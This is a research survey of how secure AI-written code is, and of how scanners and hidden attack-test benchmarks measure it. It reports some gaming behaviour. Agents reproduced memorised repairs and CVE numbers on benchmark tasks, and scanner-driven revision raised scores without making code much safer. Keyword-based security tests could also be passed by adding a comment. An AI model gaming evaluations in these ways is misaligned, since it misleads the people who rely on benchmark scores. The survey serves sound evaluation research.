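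| Participants | Secure when the task didn't mention security | Secure when the task asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 students (2017) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 students, including 18 of those above (2018) | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 42 freelancers who thought the client was real (2019) | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| 43 freelancers who knew it was a study (2020) | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

The bar for "secure" is low here. The 2019 study counted even outdated hash functions without a salt as secure. The samples are small, and largely the same team ran all four experiments using one kind of task. Still, asking for security had a large and consistent effect, which barely changed when the freelancers knew their code wasn't for a real client.

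Asking for security did not always lead to secure code. When freelancers in the 2019 study delivered code that stored passwords as plain text, the researchers, posing as the client, asked them to store the passwords securely. Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, 12 then used hashing, though only four met best practice. The other six used reversible encryption or Base64, an encoding that anyone can undo without a key. One of them described the result as very tough to decrypt. The researchers accepted anything that looked hashed because they were imitating a client who knew nothing about security.

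These experiments suggest that what developers do unprompted is a poor guide to which security requirements are customary. By that measure, hashing passwords wouldn't be customary. Yet 30 of the freelancers said in a survey that they store passwords securely even without instructions, and 14 of those 30 had first submitted insecure code. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but even that shows they knew what the profession expects. Evaluators should therefore look for custom in published standards and in what practitioners accept when asked, rather than in how often existing code includes a protection, which measures habit.

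Asking developers to write a specification first improves security only a little, and a specification can't include a requirement that its author doesn't think of. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, 138 developers wrote code to store a password, and the researchers asked 61 of them to write a specification first. Those 61 averaged 1.03 points out of 7 for security, compared with 0.47 for the rest, and more than half of the 61 scored zero.

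### Omissions, misunderstandings and slips

The developers who stored passwords as plain text and those who stored them in Base64 left them about equally exposed, but they made different mistakes. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) classified such failures in 94 entries to Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest in which teams write programs to a specification and then attack each other's programs. They distinguished protections that a team never attempted, protections that failed because the team misunderstood a security concept, and slips by teams that had the right idea. Misunderstandings appeared in 78% of the projects and slips in 21%. When teams omitted a protection, it was usually one that the specification implied but did not state, such as preventing an attacker from recording a message to a bank and sending it again.

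The contestants had some security training and knew other teams would attack their programs, so their situation resembled that of the students and freelancers whose instructions mentioned security. Asking developers for security makes them less likely to leave out protections, but it can't correct their mistaken ideas about how those protections work.

The distinction between omitted and broken protections also affects how an evaluator decides whether code is flawed. An omission is a flaw only if the program needed the protection, and deciding that takes a policy. When a protection is present but broken, its purpose is partly evident from the code. A freelancer who encodes passwords to hide them has accepted that people shouldn't be able to read them, and the code fails by that standard. Similarly, if an agent adds a login page to the invoice application but leaves the files open to anyone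 who types in their addresses, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the manager wanted a login, because hardly any owner would want one that inconveniences the team without keeping anyone out. A study that combines omissions and broken protections into a single vulnerability rate loses this difference.

### An early experiment with an AI assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied 47 people working on short security-related programming tasks. Some of the participants had an assistant based on a 2022 OpenAI Codex model. They wrote less secure code overall than those without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to produce more secure code.

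This experiment is now mostly of historical interest. The assistant supplied pieces of code on request, and the participants decided what to ask for, what to keep and how to fit it together, so the results describe people working with a particular tool. A coding agent makes most of those decisions itself. The experiment doesn't show how secure an agent's code is, or whether a person's involvement would make it more or less secure. The finding about confidence may hold up better, since people who never look at the code have even less to base their confidence on, but this needs testing with agents.

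### What carries over to agents

The most robust finding is that developers usually leave out security when a task doesn't mention it, even if they know how to provide it. Agents might do the same, but not necessarily for the same reasons. Some students thought the study was about something else, and one who had been told to store passwords securely admitted to being lazy. Freelancers also had to consider their pay, which agents don't. For a fee of €100, 12 of 18 freelancers accepted the job when it didn't mention security, but only 11 of 31 did when it was mentioned. Experiments that vary what agents are told are needed to find out whether not mentioning security affects them as strongly.

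The human results provide a baseline for those experiments. An agent that hashed passwords in half its responses to requests that didn't mention security would do better than every group in the table under the same condition. It would look worse than the people who had explicit instructions, but that comparison would be unfair.

People can also resolve a gap by asking. The people who wrote a standard can explain what they meant, as they did for some of the corrections that Pawagi and colleagues studied. Freelancers could ask their client, and the researchers had prepared replies. If a freelancer asked whether to store passwords securely, they would say "Yes, please!", and if he asked about a particular method, they would tell him to use whatever he recommended. One freelancer asked whether to store the passwords securely but delivered code that stored them in plain text before the researchers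 could reply.

An office manager would probably answer an agent in much the same way, telling it that security is wanted but leaving it to choose the method. The manager could give a much more useful answer if asked whether an outside accountant should be able to open an invoice without logging in. Asking therefore works well for settling an owner's policy, but customary protections depend on what the builder already knows.

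The manager also couldn't easily check the work. The supposed client in the freelancer study found the plain-text passwords by looking in the database and knowing what should have been there. Trying out the application wouldn't reveal the problem, because logging in works the same way whether the database holds a hash, a Base64 string or the password itself.

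## Scanning generated code for known weaknesses

The oldest way to measure the security of AI-written code is to test it for weaknesses listed in the CWE catalogue. Researchers choose a type of weakness, write a programming task that has both a safe and an unsafe solution, have a model solve it many times, scan the solutions, and report the percentage that contain the weakness. The method takes little effort to run and repeat because researchers don't need to know what a user wanted, but the percentages are easy to misread.

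### From a weakness to a percentage

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for later studies by testing GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. They took 18 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2021 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses and wrote three short, unfinished programs for each, all of which a careless programmer could easily complete in a vulnerable way. One program needs code to delete an email address from a mailing list when its owner unsubscribes. Pasting the address into the database command allows SQL injection, so safe code sends the address separately from the command.

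Copilot offered up to 25 ways to finish each program. The researchers discarded those that wouldn't compile and checked the rest for the one weakness that the program invited. Where possible, they used CodeQL, a static analyser from GitHub that can, for example, trace text from a web form into a database command. They checked the other programs by hand. They counted doubtful cases as safe, such as when Copilot built a dangerous command but stopped before using it. They did not check whether the code worked or whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses they found.

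In this main experiment, 477 of 1,084 programs (44%) were vulnerable. The researchers also tried 17 variations of a single SQL injection task, where 152 of 407 programs (37%) were vulnerable. In 18 hardware design tasks, 56 of 198 programs (28%) were vulnerable. Across all 89 scenarios, about 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

The design is still in use, though Copilot has changed a great deal since 2021. The most current figures are in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits when people worry about AI-written code, and it checks the code with its own product. The report's 80 tasks cover four weaknesses in four languages, with five tasks for each combination. Each task is a single function with part of the code replaced by a comment describing what the missing code should do. Almost all the code compiled, but in summer 2026 the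 11 models tested passed about 56% of the security checks on average, compared with 55% in Veracode's first report. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, and six of the others passed between 50% and 53%.

Veracode tested the models without the tools and repeated test runs that coding agents use. An agent could have read the rest of the project or run a scanner itself.

For *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) had nine models write small C programs on varied subjects that weren't chosen to invite a particular flaw, and collected 331,000 programs that compiled. At least 62% were vulnerable according to ESBMC, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program go wrong. In an earlier study of 112,000 programs written by GPT-3.5-turbo, the figure was 51%.

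### Why 40% is not the share of all code that is vulnerable

Pearce and colleagues chose tasks that offer an opening for a particular flaw. Their 40% therefore estimates how often Copilot took the unsafe route when there was one. The share of all generated code that is vulnerable also depends on how common such openings are:

P(vulnerable) = P(opening) × P(vulnerable | opening) + P(no opening) × P(vulnerable | no opening)

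If one programming task in ten had an opening for a vulnerability and the rest were always safe, a 40% vulnerability rate on the tasks with openings would mean that 4% of all tasks would produce vulnerable code. The 40% rate could also be too low for a whole application, which may have many openings. If an application had ten openings and the model had a 40% chance of taking the unsafe route at each, independently of the others, the application would have at least one flaw more than 99% of the time.

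The choices probably aren't independent. In the control version of the SQL injection task, 6 of Copilot's 25 programs were vulnerable. When Pearce and colleagues added another database function, none of 18 programs were vulnerable if that function was written safely, and 17 of 18 were if it was unsafe. Models have changed since then, but if they still copy the style of the surrounding code, flaws will cluster in some applications and be rare in others. Converting a rate measured on isolated functions into a rate for applications requires knowing how much the flaws cluster.

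The average also depends on which weaknesses the researchers included. In the main Copilot experiment, 58 of 66 programs (88%) were vulnerable on tasks where the code could easily use a null pointer, a reference to memory that doesn't exist. Only 12 of 63 (19%) were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a web page run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

The spread in Veracode's results is just as wide. The mean pass rate was 87% for choosing a sound encryption method and 83% for SQL injection, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. In log injection, an attacker types a line break into a field such as a username, and the text after it appears in the program's log as a separate, forged entry. The average pass rate would have been about 85% with only the first two weaknesses and about 14% with only the last two. An overall figure near one half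 mostly reflects the decision to include two weaknesses that models usually avoid and two that they usually introduce.

Veracode's explanation for the difference is that the safe way to write a database query is the same wherever the data comes from, while preventing log injection requires knowing which text came from a user. A model that completes a single function can't see where the text came from, and Veracode tried to avoid variable names that would make the answer obvious. The low pass rate therefore partly reflects this missing information. The failures are still informative, because a cautious programmer might clean all the text anyway, but an agent with access to the whole project might be able to trace where the text came from.

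How researchers count flaws also matters. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven older AI tools 81 prompts based on the Copilot scenarios, rewritten in ordinary language. They looked for any of 12 weaknesses, not only the one each prompt invited.

| Study | Code examined | What counted as a flaw | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 1,689 programs from 89 scenarios | The one weakness that the scenario invited | About 40% |
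| Tihanyi and colleagues | 331,000 small C programs | Mainly memory and arithmetic errors | At least 62% |
| Morkonda and colleagues | 567 pieces of Python code | Any of 12 weaknesses | 73% to 90%, depending on the tool |
| Veracode | 80 tasks for each of 11 models | The one weakness that the task invited | About 44% |

This table shouldn't be read as a trend. Morkonda and colleagues tested different tools from Pearce and colleagues and also used GPT-4o to find weaknesses that CodeQL couldn't, so the counting rule doesn't explain the whole difference between their results. But it clearly explains some of it. For example, most of the cases in which code exposed sensitive information came from prompts that invited some other weakness.

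Researchers can also avoid handpicked tasks by scanning code that people have already put to use. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) did this with code from public projects. The results then depend on which projects the researchers could find.

### A program that adds two numbers

Tihanyi and colleagues avoided choosing tasks for their flaws, but their 62% still depends on the choice of language and on what ESBMC looks for. ESBMC translates a program into logic and asks whether it can reach a bad state within *k* steps:

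I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

Here *I* describes how the program can start, *T* describes the steps it can take, and φ is true of acceptable states. If some set of values makes the whole formula true, those values describe a run that reaches an unacceptable state. Finding a specific failing run makes false alarms less likely than with a tool that only looks for suspicious patterns.

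The tool defines the security policy φ, which covers errors such as writing outside an array, dividing by zero, or producing a number too large for the computer to store. It doesn't cover SQL injection or cross-site scripting, because nobody has a general mathematical model of how databases and browsers interpret text. A program that passes could still have either flaw, and programs that the tool couldn't finish checking don't count as vulnerable, so the researchers say that "at least" 62% of the programs are vulnerable.

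Their opening example is a program generated by GPT-4 that reads two numbers from the user and adds them. ESBMC reports three vulnerabilities: the sum may be too large to store, and each of the two lines that read a number may overflow a buffer. If someone enters 2,147,483,647 and 1, the program gives a negative answer.

That is certainly a bug, but whether it is a security flaw depends on who supplies the numbers and how the program uses the result. Someone who enters a huge number into a calculator on their own computer gets a wrong answer and harms nobody. If a server used the same addition to decide how much memory to reserve for a stranger's upload, the stranger might be able to write outside that memory. A proof that φ can fail doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the 62% includes both dangerous flaws and errors that no attacker could use.

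### Errors in both directions

Scanners also make mistakes on the weaknesses they are designed to detect. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular scanners with manual review on 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks. One reviewer checked every sample for the weakness its task invited, and a second independently checked one sample from each task.

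The reviewers found 61% of the code secure. Semgrep, which looks for patterns in code, rated 60% secure, but it agreed with the reviewers on only 65% of the individual pieces. It missed nearly half of the vulnerable code, and nearly half of its warnings were false, so the two kinds of error almost cancelled out in the overall rate. CodeQL rated 80% secure. It missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable code, and a third of its warnings were false.

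One of the missed flaws was in code that should redirect visitors only to addresses on a permitted domain. The code compared the address with a pattern, but an attacker might get around this by putting the permitted domain before an @ sign and a malicious domain after it, because a browser would go to the malicious one. Neither scanner reported a problem, probably because the code contained a check, even though the check didn't work.

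The balance between missed flaws and false alarms depends heavily on the tasks. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the scanners Semgrep and Bandit on code written by three models. On SecEvalPlus, a set of Python tasks with security tests, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The scanners flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. On RiskyPy, which includes only tasks that tended to produce scanner warnings, the scanners flagged between 76% and 90% of the working programs. An AI judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged programs as safe.

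The judge could be wrong too, so the researchers had two experienced engineers label 50 of the RiskyPy programs. The engineers agreed on only 33. One considered 30 programs secure and the other only 17, mainly because the second was stricter. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two engineers scored 0.36, while Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers scored 0.94.

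The most likely explanation is that the two pairs answered different questions. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness. The engineers had to decide whether a program contained any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task, so they had to imagine that context. The people and the code also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But we would expect this result if much of the disagreement about whether code is secure were disagreement about the policy.

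### Code that is secure because it doesn't work

Like programs that do nothing, broken programs can raise a security score if a study doesn't check whether the code works.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, examined three methods for making models write safer code. One, SafeCoder, trains a model on examples of secure code. They requested 670 programs from a version of the small model CodeLlama-7B trained this way, and checked them with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and tests of whether the code both worked and was secure. They report that 54.6% of the programs were secure according to CodeQL, but only 10.2% also worked and passed every other check.

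The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper's numbers conflict. Its results table gives 64.8% for CodeQL, and 54.6% is Bandit's figure. The 10.2% is nearly the same as the 10.1% that GPT-4o judged secure, but it is higher than the 3.0% that passed the tests, which is impossible if code had to pass the tests to be included. Whichever figures are right, the scanners rated more than half of the requested programs secure, and only a small fraction were both secure and working. For PromSec, a method that keeps revising code until a scanner stops finding problems, CodeQL rated 98.5% of the programs secure, but 60% of them didn't work.

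This is less of a problem with newer models, which write working code much more often. Veracode doesn't test whether code works either, but its staff checked a small sample by hand and found that code was extremely rarely secure only because it didn't do the job.

The problem can return when someone uses the same scanner to improve code and to measure the improvement. Lunghi and colleagues tried four ways of giving models a scanner's warnings on the RiskyPy tasks. In all 12 combinations of method and model, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly. The share that worked and that the AI judge rated secure rose significantly in only two. An agent that scans its own code until the warnings stop might therefore do much better on a scanner-based evaluation without writing much safer code.

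### When the scanner contradicts the task

In the same study, Lunghi and colleagues found a scanner rule that conflicted with a written requirement. BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks finished web servers, requires each server to listen on 0.0.0.0, so that it accepts connections on all of the machine's network addresses. Each server runs in an isolated container, and the tests couldn't reach it otherwise. Semgrep has a rule that warns against this setting.

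The researchers ran Semgrep after every line that a model wrote. When Semgrep produced a warning, they deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and had the model continue. The prompt told the model to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task. In 83 cases, the rule produced a warning and the model had written a working server without this guidance. In 79 of them, the model removed the required setting anyway.

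Models that followed the warning typically had the server accept connections only from its own machine, so neither attackers nor users could reach it. With one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of servers that the attacks broke into fell from 32% to 22%. But the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 39% to 29%.

Semgrep's rule is often sensible. A developer testing an unfinished application in a café doesn't want everyone on the café's network to be able to open it. In many finished systems, a separate server handles outside connections and passes them on, so the application only has to accept connections from its own machine. But BaxBench's specification set a different policy, and Semgrep checks only the code. Because the requirement was explicit, we can tell that the scanner was wrong about this program.

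If the agent building the invoice application followed the same warning, and nothing else forwarded outside connections to the application, the manager could open it on the computer that runs it but the rest of the team couldn't open it from theirs. The manager would soon notice, because sharing was the purpose of the request. Other conflicts are harder to spot, because an informal request often doesn't state the requirement that a scanner's warning conflicts with.

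For example, about a quarter of the 995 flaws that Morkonda and colleagues counted came from one setting, the debug mode of Flask, a popular toolkit for building web applications in Python. Debug mode opens a console in the browser that can run any code. This is useful for testing on a laptop, but on a public website it could let a stranger take over the server. The prompts didn't say where the code would run. Counting debug mode as a flaw is defensible, since someone who doesn't read the code may well put it online unchanged, but the count depends on an assumption about how the code will be used.

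### Which requirements a scanner can represent

A scanner applies the same rules to every program unless someone writes custom ones. It is therefore best suited to finding defects that would be flaws in almost any program and that are recognisable in the code. Many defects fit this description, including the common forms of SQL injection and writing outside a memory buffer. For these, a confirmed finding is good evidence of a flaw even if the user never mentioned security. An unconfirmed warning is weaker evidence because many are false, and an absence of warnings is even weaker evidence that the code has no such flaws.

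Scanners can also check for some customary requirements. For example, a rule can forbid storing passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function. Such rules need updating, because developers once considered MD5 acceptable, and later a single round of a newer function. Rules are harder to write for protections that can take many forms or that depend on the application. Pearce and colleagues checked password storage and file uploads by hand. They noted that which uploads are dangerous depends on the application, so they wrote limits into the tasks, such as accepting only PDF files.

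A scanner can check code against an owner's policy only after someone supplies the policy, because the code doesn't contain it. The instructions for one Copilot task called for a page that only administrators could open. Because the rule was explicit, the researchers could tell that 8 of the 23 programs broke it.

These studies mostly left such requirements out. Pearce and colleagues excluded missing authorisation because it usually comes from the design of a whole system rather than a particular coding error. Veracode excluded flaws in which an attacker chooses which file a program opens, because the model has no information about which files a given application should allow. These choices were reasonable for studies that needed clear verdicts, but the resulting percentages therefore contain almost no information about access control. An agent could pass all 80 of Veracode's tasks and still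 build an invoice application in which customers can read each other's invoices.

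## Running hidden attack tests on agents' code

A test can sign in as one customer and request another customer's invoice, which no scanner does. If the invoice comes back, the test has shown that this can happen, and nobody has to infer it from the code. But someone must first have decided that the request should fail. Benchmarks for coding agents mostly take such decisions from past repairs of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each repair indicates what the maintainers thought the code should have prevented.

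### Turning a repair into a task

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from past changes to Python projects that each repaired a known vulnerability and added tests. For each change, the researchers go back to the version just before the repair and have an AI agent delete the whole feature that contained the flaw. Another AI agent writes a request for the missing feature, without hints on how to build it. The coding agent under evaluation gets the project and the request, and rebuilds the feature. The researchers then run the project's older tests to check whether the feature works, and the tests added with the repair to check whether the flaw is back.

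One task comes from GitPython, a library that lets Python programs use Git, a version-control tool. The agent must rebuild a missing feature that copies a project from another computer. Some Git options make Git run other programs, so the repaired version of the feature checks for unsafe options before copying. An agent that leaves out this check passes the functional tests but fails the security tests.

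Zhao and colleagues keep a task only if three versions of the project produce the following results.

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Feature with the flaw | pass | fail |
| Repaired feature | pass | pass |

The second row shows that the security tests detect the flaw and don't just check whether the feature works. The third shows that code can pass both sets of tests.

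The repair in effect becomes the security policy. Π(*r*) is the set of policies compatible with the request, and the security tests enforce the one that the maintainers chose for their own users. The agent never sees this policy, and nobody has to write it down except as tests.

Suppose two companies each sell an invoice application with numbered links, and customers discover that they can open each other's invoices. One company fixes this by requiring a login, the other by switching to long random links. A benchmark built from the first fix would fail an agent that chose random links, while a benchmark built from the second would pass the same code. An agent that required a login would pass the first benchmark but might fail the second's functional tests, because an accountant without a login could no longer open the invoice.

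Zhao and colleagues try to tie the repair to the request. A third AI agent matches each line of the repaired feature with something the request asks for, and if a line goes beyond the request, the process starts again with a larger deletion. But a line that checks for unsafe options matches a request to copy a project only if the reader assumes that copying should be safe.

Some tests are stricter than any reasonable policy would be. Endor Labs, a security company, runs newer agents on the SusVibes tasks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) explains that the company leaves "overly strict" tasks out of its scores because their tests require implementation details that an agent is extremely unlikely to guess. It still uses these tasks to check for memorization, since an agent that passes one may have remembered the published repair.

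### Why ordinary use doesn't reveal the flaw

The security tests have to include attacks because flawed and repaired code usually behave the same on ordinary inputs. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents 307 tasks, each a short description with functional and security tests. One asks for a function that reads a file from a particular folder, interprets it as YAML (a text format for settings and data), and returns the contents. If the file contains a list, a secure program and a flawed one both return it. They differ when the file name is ../../etc/passwd, which leads out of the folder to the server's list of user accounts, or when the file contains an instruction to run code.

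A vulnerable program and a secure one can produce the same output even when attacked. In another example from Patir and colleagues, two programs receive a malicious file path, return nothing and exit normally. A record of which lines ran shows that one program tried to open the file and failed, while the other rejected the path without trying to open it. The researchers therefore have a language model read these records and judge whether the program defended itself. On 307 cases that people had also judged, including both functional and security tests, the model made 36 errors, wrongly passing 16 programs and wrongly failing 20.

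They also respond to the objection that "secure" is undefined without a use case. Each test specifies one attack and an effect it must not achieve, and a program may prevent that effect in any way. They maintain that none of these attacks should succeed in any deployment. In this report's terms, they claim that a successful attack violates every policy in Π(*r*).

This is convincing for the YAML function, whose description names the folder it should read from. It is less convincing for access control, which the benchmark also covers, because owners may differ on who should be allowed in. The example with identical outputs is also somewhat unclear, because the careless program returned nothing to the attacker. Whether the attack succeeded depends on whether the program was forbidden to open the file or only to reveal its contents.

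Patir and colleagues tested three coding agents. Codex with GPT-5.4 passed all the functional and security tests on 24.3% of the Python tasks. OpenHands, an open-source harness, did so on 9.5% with the same model. The rate therefore describes the model and the harness together.

Their review of failed programs shows that underspecification also affects functional scores. In 14 of 15 functional failures, the description hadn't specified the form of the answer, and the program returned it in the wrong one, for example wrapped in extra structure. Most of the security failures involved protections that didn't work. Of ten programs that failed to control their input, nine included a check that didn't stop the attack. In such cases, the check is evidence that the program needed some protection there.

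### Passing checks but missing the security goal

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents produce working but insecure code. The researchers ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks and obtained 1,030 usable results. Of these, 252 passed the available functional checks but were flagged by either the static analyser Bandit or a score based on risky patterns. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 as "silent failures", in which the code misses the security intent of the task.

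In 82 of the 170 cases (48.2%), the agent left out a protection. In 52 (30.6%), it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 (21.2%), it added a protection that was too weak. In one task, an agent had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but still passed the input to the command line.

Some frameworks divide the work among agents with different roles, but this often didn't make the code more secure. In one case, the planning agent left out the requirement that file paths from users stay within a safe folder, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the code because it had all the requested features.

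The phrase "security intent" is reasonable for most of these tasks, because the prompts either contained insecure code for the agent to make secure or named the vulnerability to repair. The agents therefore usually missed a goal they had been given. But in nine of the 170 cases, whether the code was secure depended on deployment conditions that the task didn't specify, and in one the purpose of the repair was ambiguous. Those ten cases look undetermined, although the study counts them as failures.

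The study is more useful for describing failures than for estimating how common they are. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old by 2026 standards. The researchers chose tasks to reveal new patterns, and they manually reviewed only code flagged by their automatic checks.

### Scores from 2025 and since

The first large benchmark of this kind, *BaxBench* (2025), combines 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks to make 392 tasks. Experts wrote the attacks on the servers, so the policy comes from the experts rather than from a past repair. One scenario resembles the archive problem in the invoice application. Its server converts ZIP files, and the tests check whether an attacker can read secrets or overwrite or delete files.

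SusVibes tests agents on tasks set in existing projects. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has 186 tasks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* reports results for 12 combinations of model and harness, of which Claude 4 Sonnet with the SWE-agent harness produced working code most often. Its solutions worked on 57% of the tasks, but they both worked and were secure on 11.8%, so about four out of five working solutions were insecure.

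Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibeBench*, argued that the version just before a repair is the wrong starting point, because the developer may have made the mistake years earlier, in different code and for a different purpose. They searched for the change that first introduced each flaw, and confirmed each candidate by checking that an attack program worked after the change but not before it. Of 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities, 254 passed this procedure, and 105 became tasks after further checks. All the tasks involve memory errors in C or C++. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

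SecureVibeBench's tasks all concern memory errors, so what counts as a vulnerability is unusually clear and hardly depends on the code's owner. Its comparison with people needs more care, because Chen and colleagues test agents only in situations where a human wrote insecure code. The human score is therefore zero by construction, and an agent that scores 23.8% has not shown that it writes safer code than people do.

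These scores are from 2025 models, and newer ones do better. In Endor Labs' tests on the SusVibes tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code for 87.2% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 37.4%. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 82.1% and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 67.6% and 20.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same harness. Endor Labs sells security products. Its prompt also tells agents to follow security best practices, so these results don't cover requests that leave security out.

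The results also exclude solutions that Endor Labs considers cheating. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes agents that reproduced long comments from the published repair word for word, or included a CVE number that nobody had given them. Claude Opus 5's secure score fell from 46.4% to 32.4% when the company removed such solutions. Developers may use what they remember, but an agent could not recall a repair for the invoice application because none has been published.

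The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of model. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure servers for 56.1% of BaxBench tasks when the prompt didn't mention security. The same model scored 8.4% in Endor Labs' tests on SusVibes tasks, even though that prompt did mention security. The harness and scoring rules also differed, but neither figure alone can be treated as the rate at which Opus 4.5 writes secure code.

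### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It draws on 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public CVE records and 35 that security experts adapted from their companies' Java code. Each vulnerability became three tasks of different sizes, for a total of 450 tasks in seven programming languages, covering 24 types of weakness. In the smallest, the agent fills in one or more missing functions. In the next, it writes whole files, and in the largest, it rebuilds a substantial part of the project, or all of it if the project is small.

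Many of the security tests that Wu and colleagues had inherited only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. With an AI agent's help, experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, the researchers pasted the text of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and made sure that the code still failed.

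They also took care to keep security out of the task descriptions. One AI agent wrote the descriptions from the vulnerable version without seeing the repair. A second agent, which did see the repair, rewrote any statement that revealed it or was true only of the vulnerable version. Five experts then checked the result. Every statement is meant to be true of both versions, so the description doesn't show which one is acceptable, and the verdict depends entirely on the hidden tests.

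Six agents tried each task once, without internet access and at the highest effort setting available. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, and the other five ran in Claude Code. The joint pass rate is the share of all tasks where the agent's code passes both the functional and the security tests.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
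| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% |

Broken code explains little of the gap. Of Fable 5's programs, 91.1% worked, but only 27.6% of those were also secure, so about 25% passed both tests. Secure code that didn't work distorted some of the scanner studies, but it was rare here. Fable 5 produced it once in 450 tasks.

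The agents were also inconsistent. Fable 5 passed all three versions of a task for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities. Of the 450 tasks, 198 were passed by at least one agent, but only 19 were passed by all six.

Like the Copilot tasks, every task here contains an opening for a flaw, so the scores don't estimate how often agents write insecure code in general. For the CVE tasks, Wu and colleagues also favoured large projects and repairs that changed many files and lines, to get difficult cases. But the security tests for each task check for only one past vulnerability. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that attack tests give an upper bound on security because they can't try every malicious input. That is true for an owner who shares the tested policy, but the score may be too low for one who wants behaviour that fails the tests.

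Memory can affect the scores differently here than in the Endor Labs tests. Experts reviewed 20 failures by each agent and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and especially Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. A model that remembers a project may therefore recall either the vulnerability or the fix, depending partly on which version it saw more often in training.

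Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen team makes Qwen3.8-Max and supplied the computing resources. That model also helped write the tests and wrote the task descriptions. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this helped it, since it ranked in the middle of the field. But it might have ranked lower without this involvement, so its rank doesn't rule out an advantage. The concern applies less directly to the other five scores.

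Wu and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or their successors. If those models improved on this benchmark as much as they did on SusVibes, they would score well above 25%, but a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

### From memory errors to leaked passwords

The averages hide large differences between types of weakness. Wu and colleagues group the 24 types into eight families, which have these rates when results from all six agents are pooled.

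| Family | What the protection has to do | Vulnerabilities | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Keep reads and writes within valid memory | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Keep file access within the intended folder and file types | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | Keep a user's text from becoming a command | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Turn stored or uploaded data back into objects without running code | 7 | 19.0% |
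| Access control | Check who is making the request | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Reject harmful or excessive input | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Limit what the server fetches for a user | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Keep secret data out of the output | 8 | 0.7% |

The last row covers eight vulnerabilities, with three tasks for each and six agents attempting every task. One of those 144 attempts succeeded. Eight vulnerabilities is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the top and bottom of the table.

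Wu and colleagues think agents include protections that are part of writing good code, such as checking whether a list is empty, but rarely add policies that aren't visible in the code, such as which data to withhold. Their cases partly support this.

One task in the deserialization family is to write the part of a Java application that exports settings to a ZIP archive and imports them again. Under the 208-line description, each file in the archive is "parsed as YAML into a mapping", and the programmer chooses the method. The library's default YAML reader creates any kind of Java object named in a file, including objects that write to the disk or contact another computer. A safe version of the reader does not do this.

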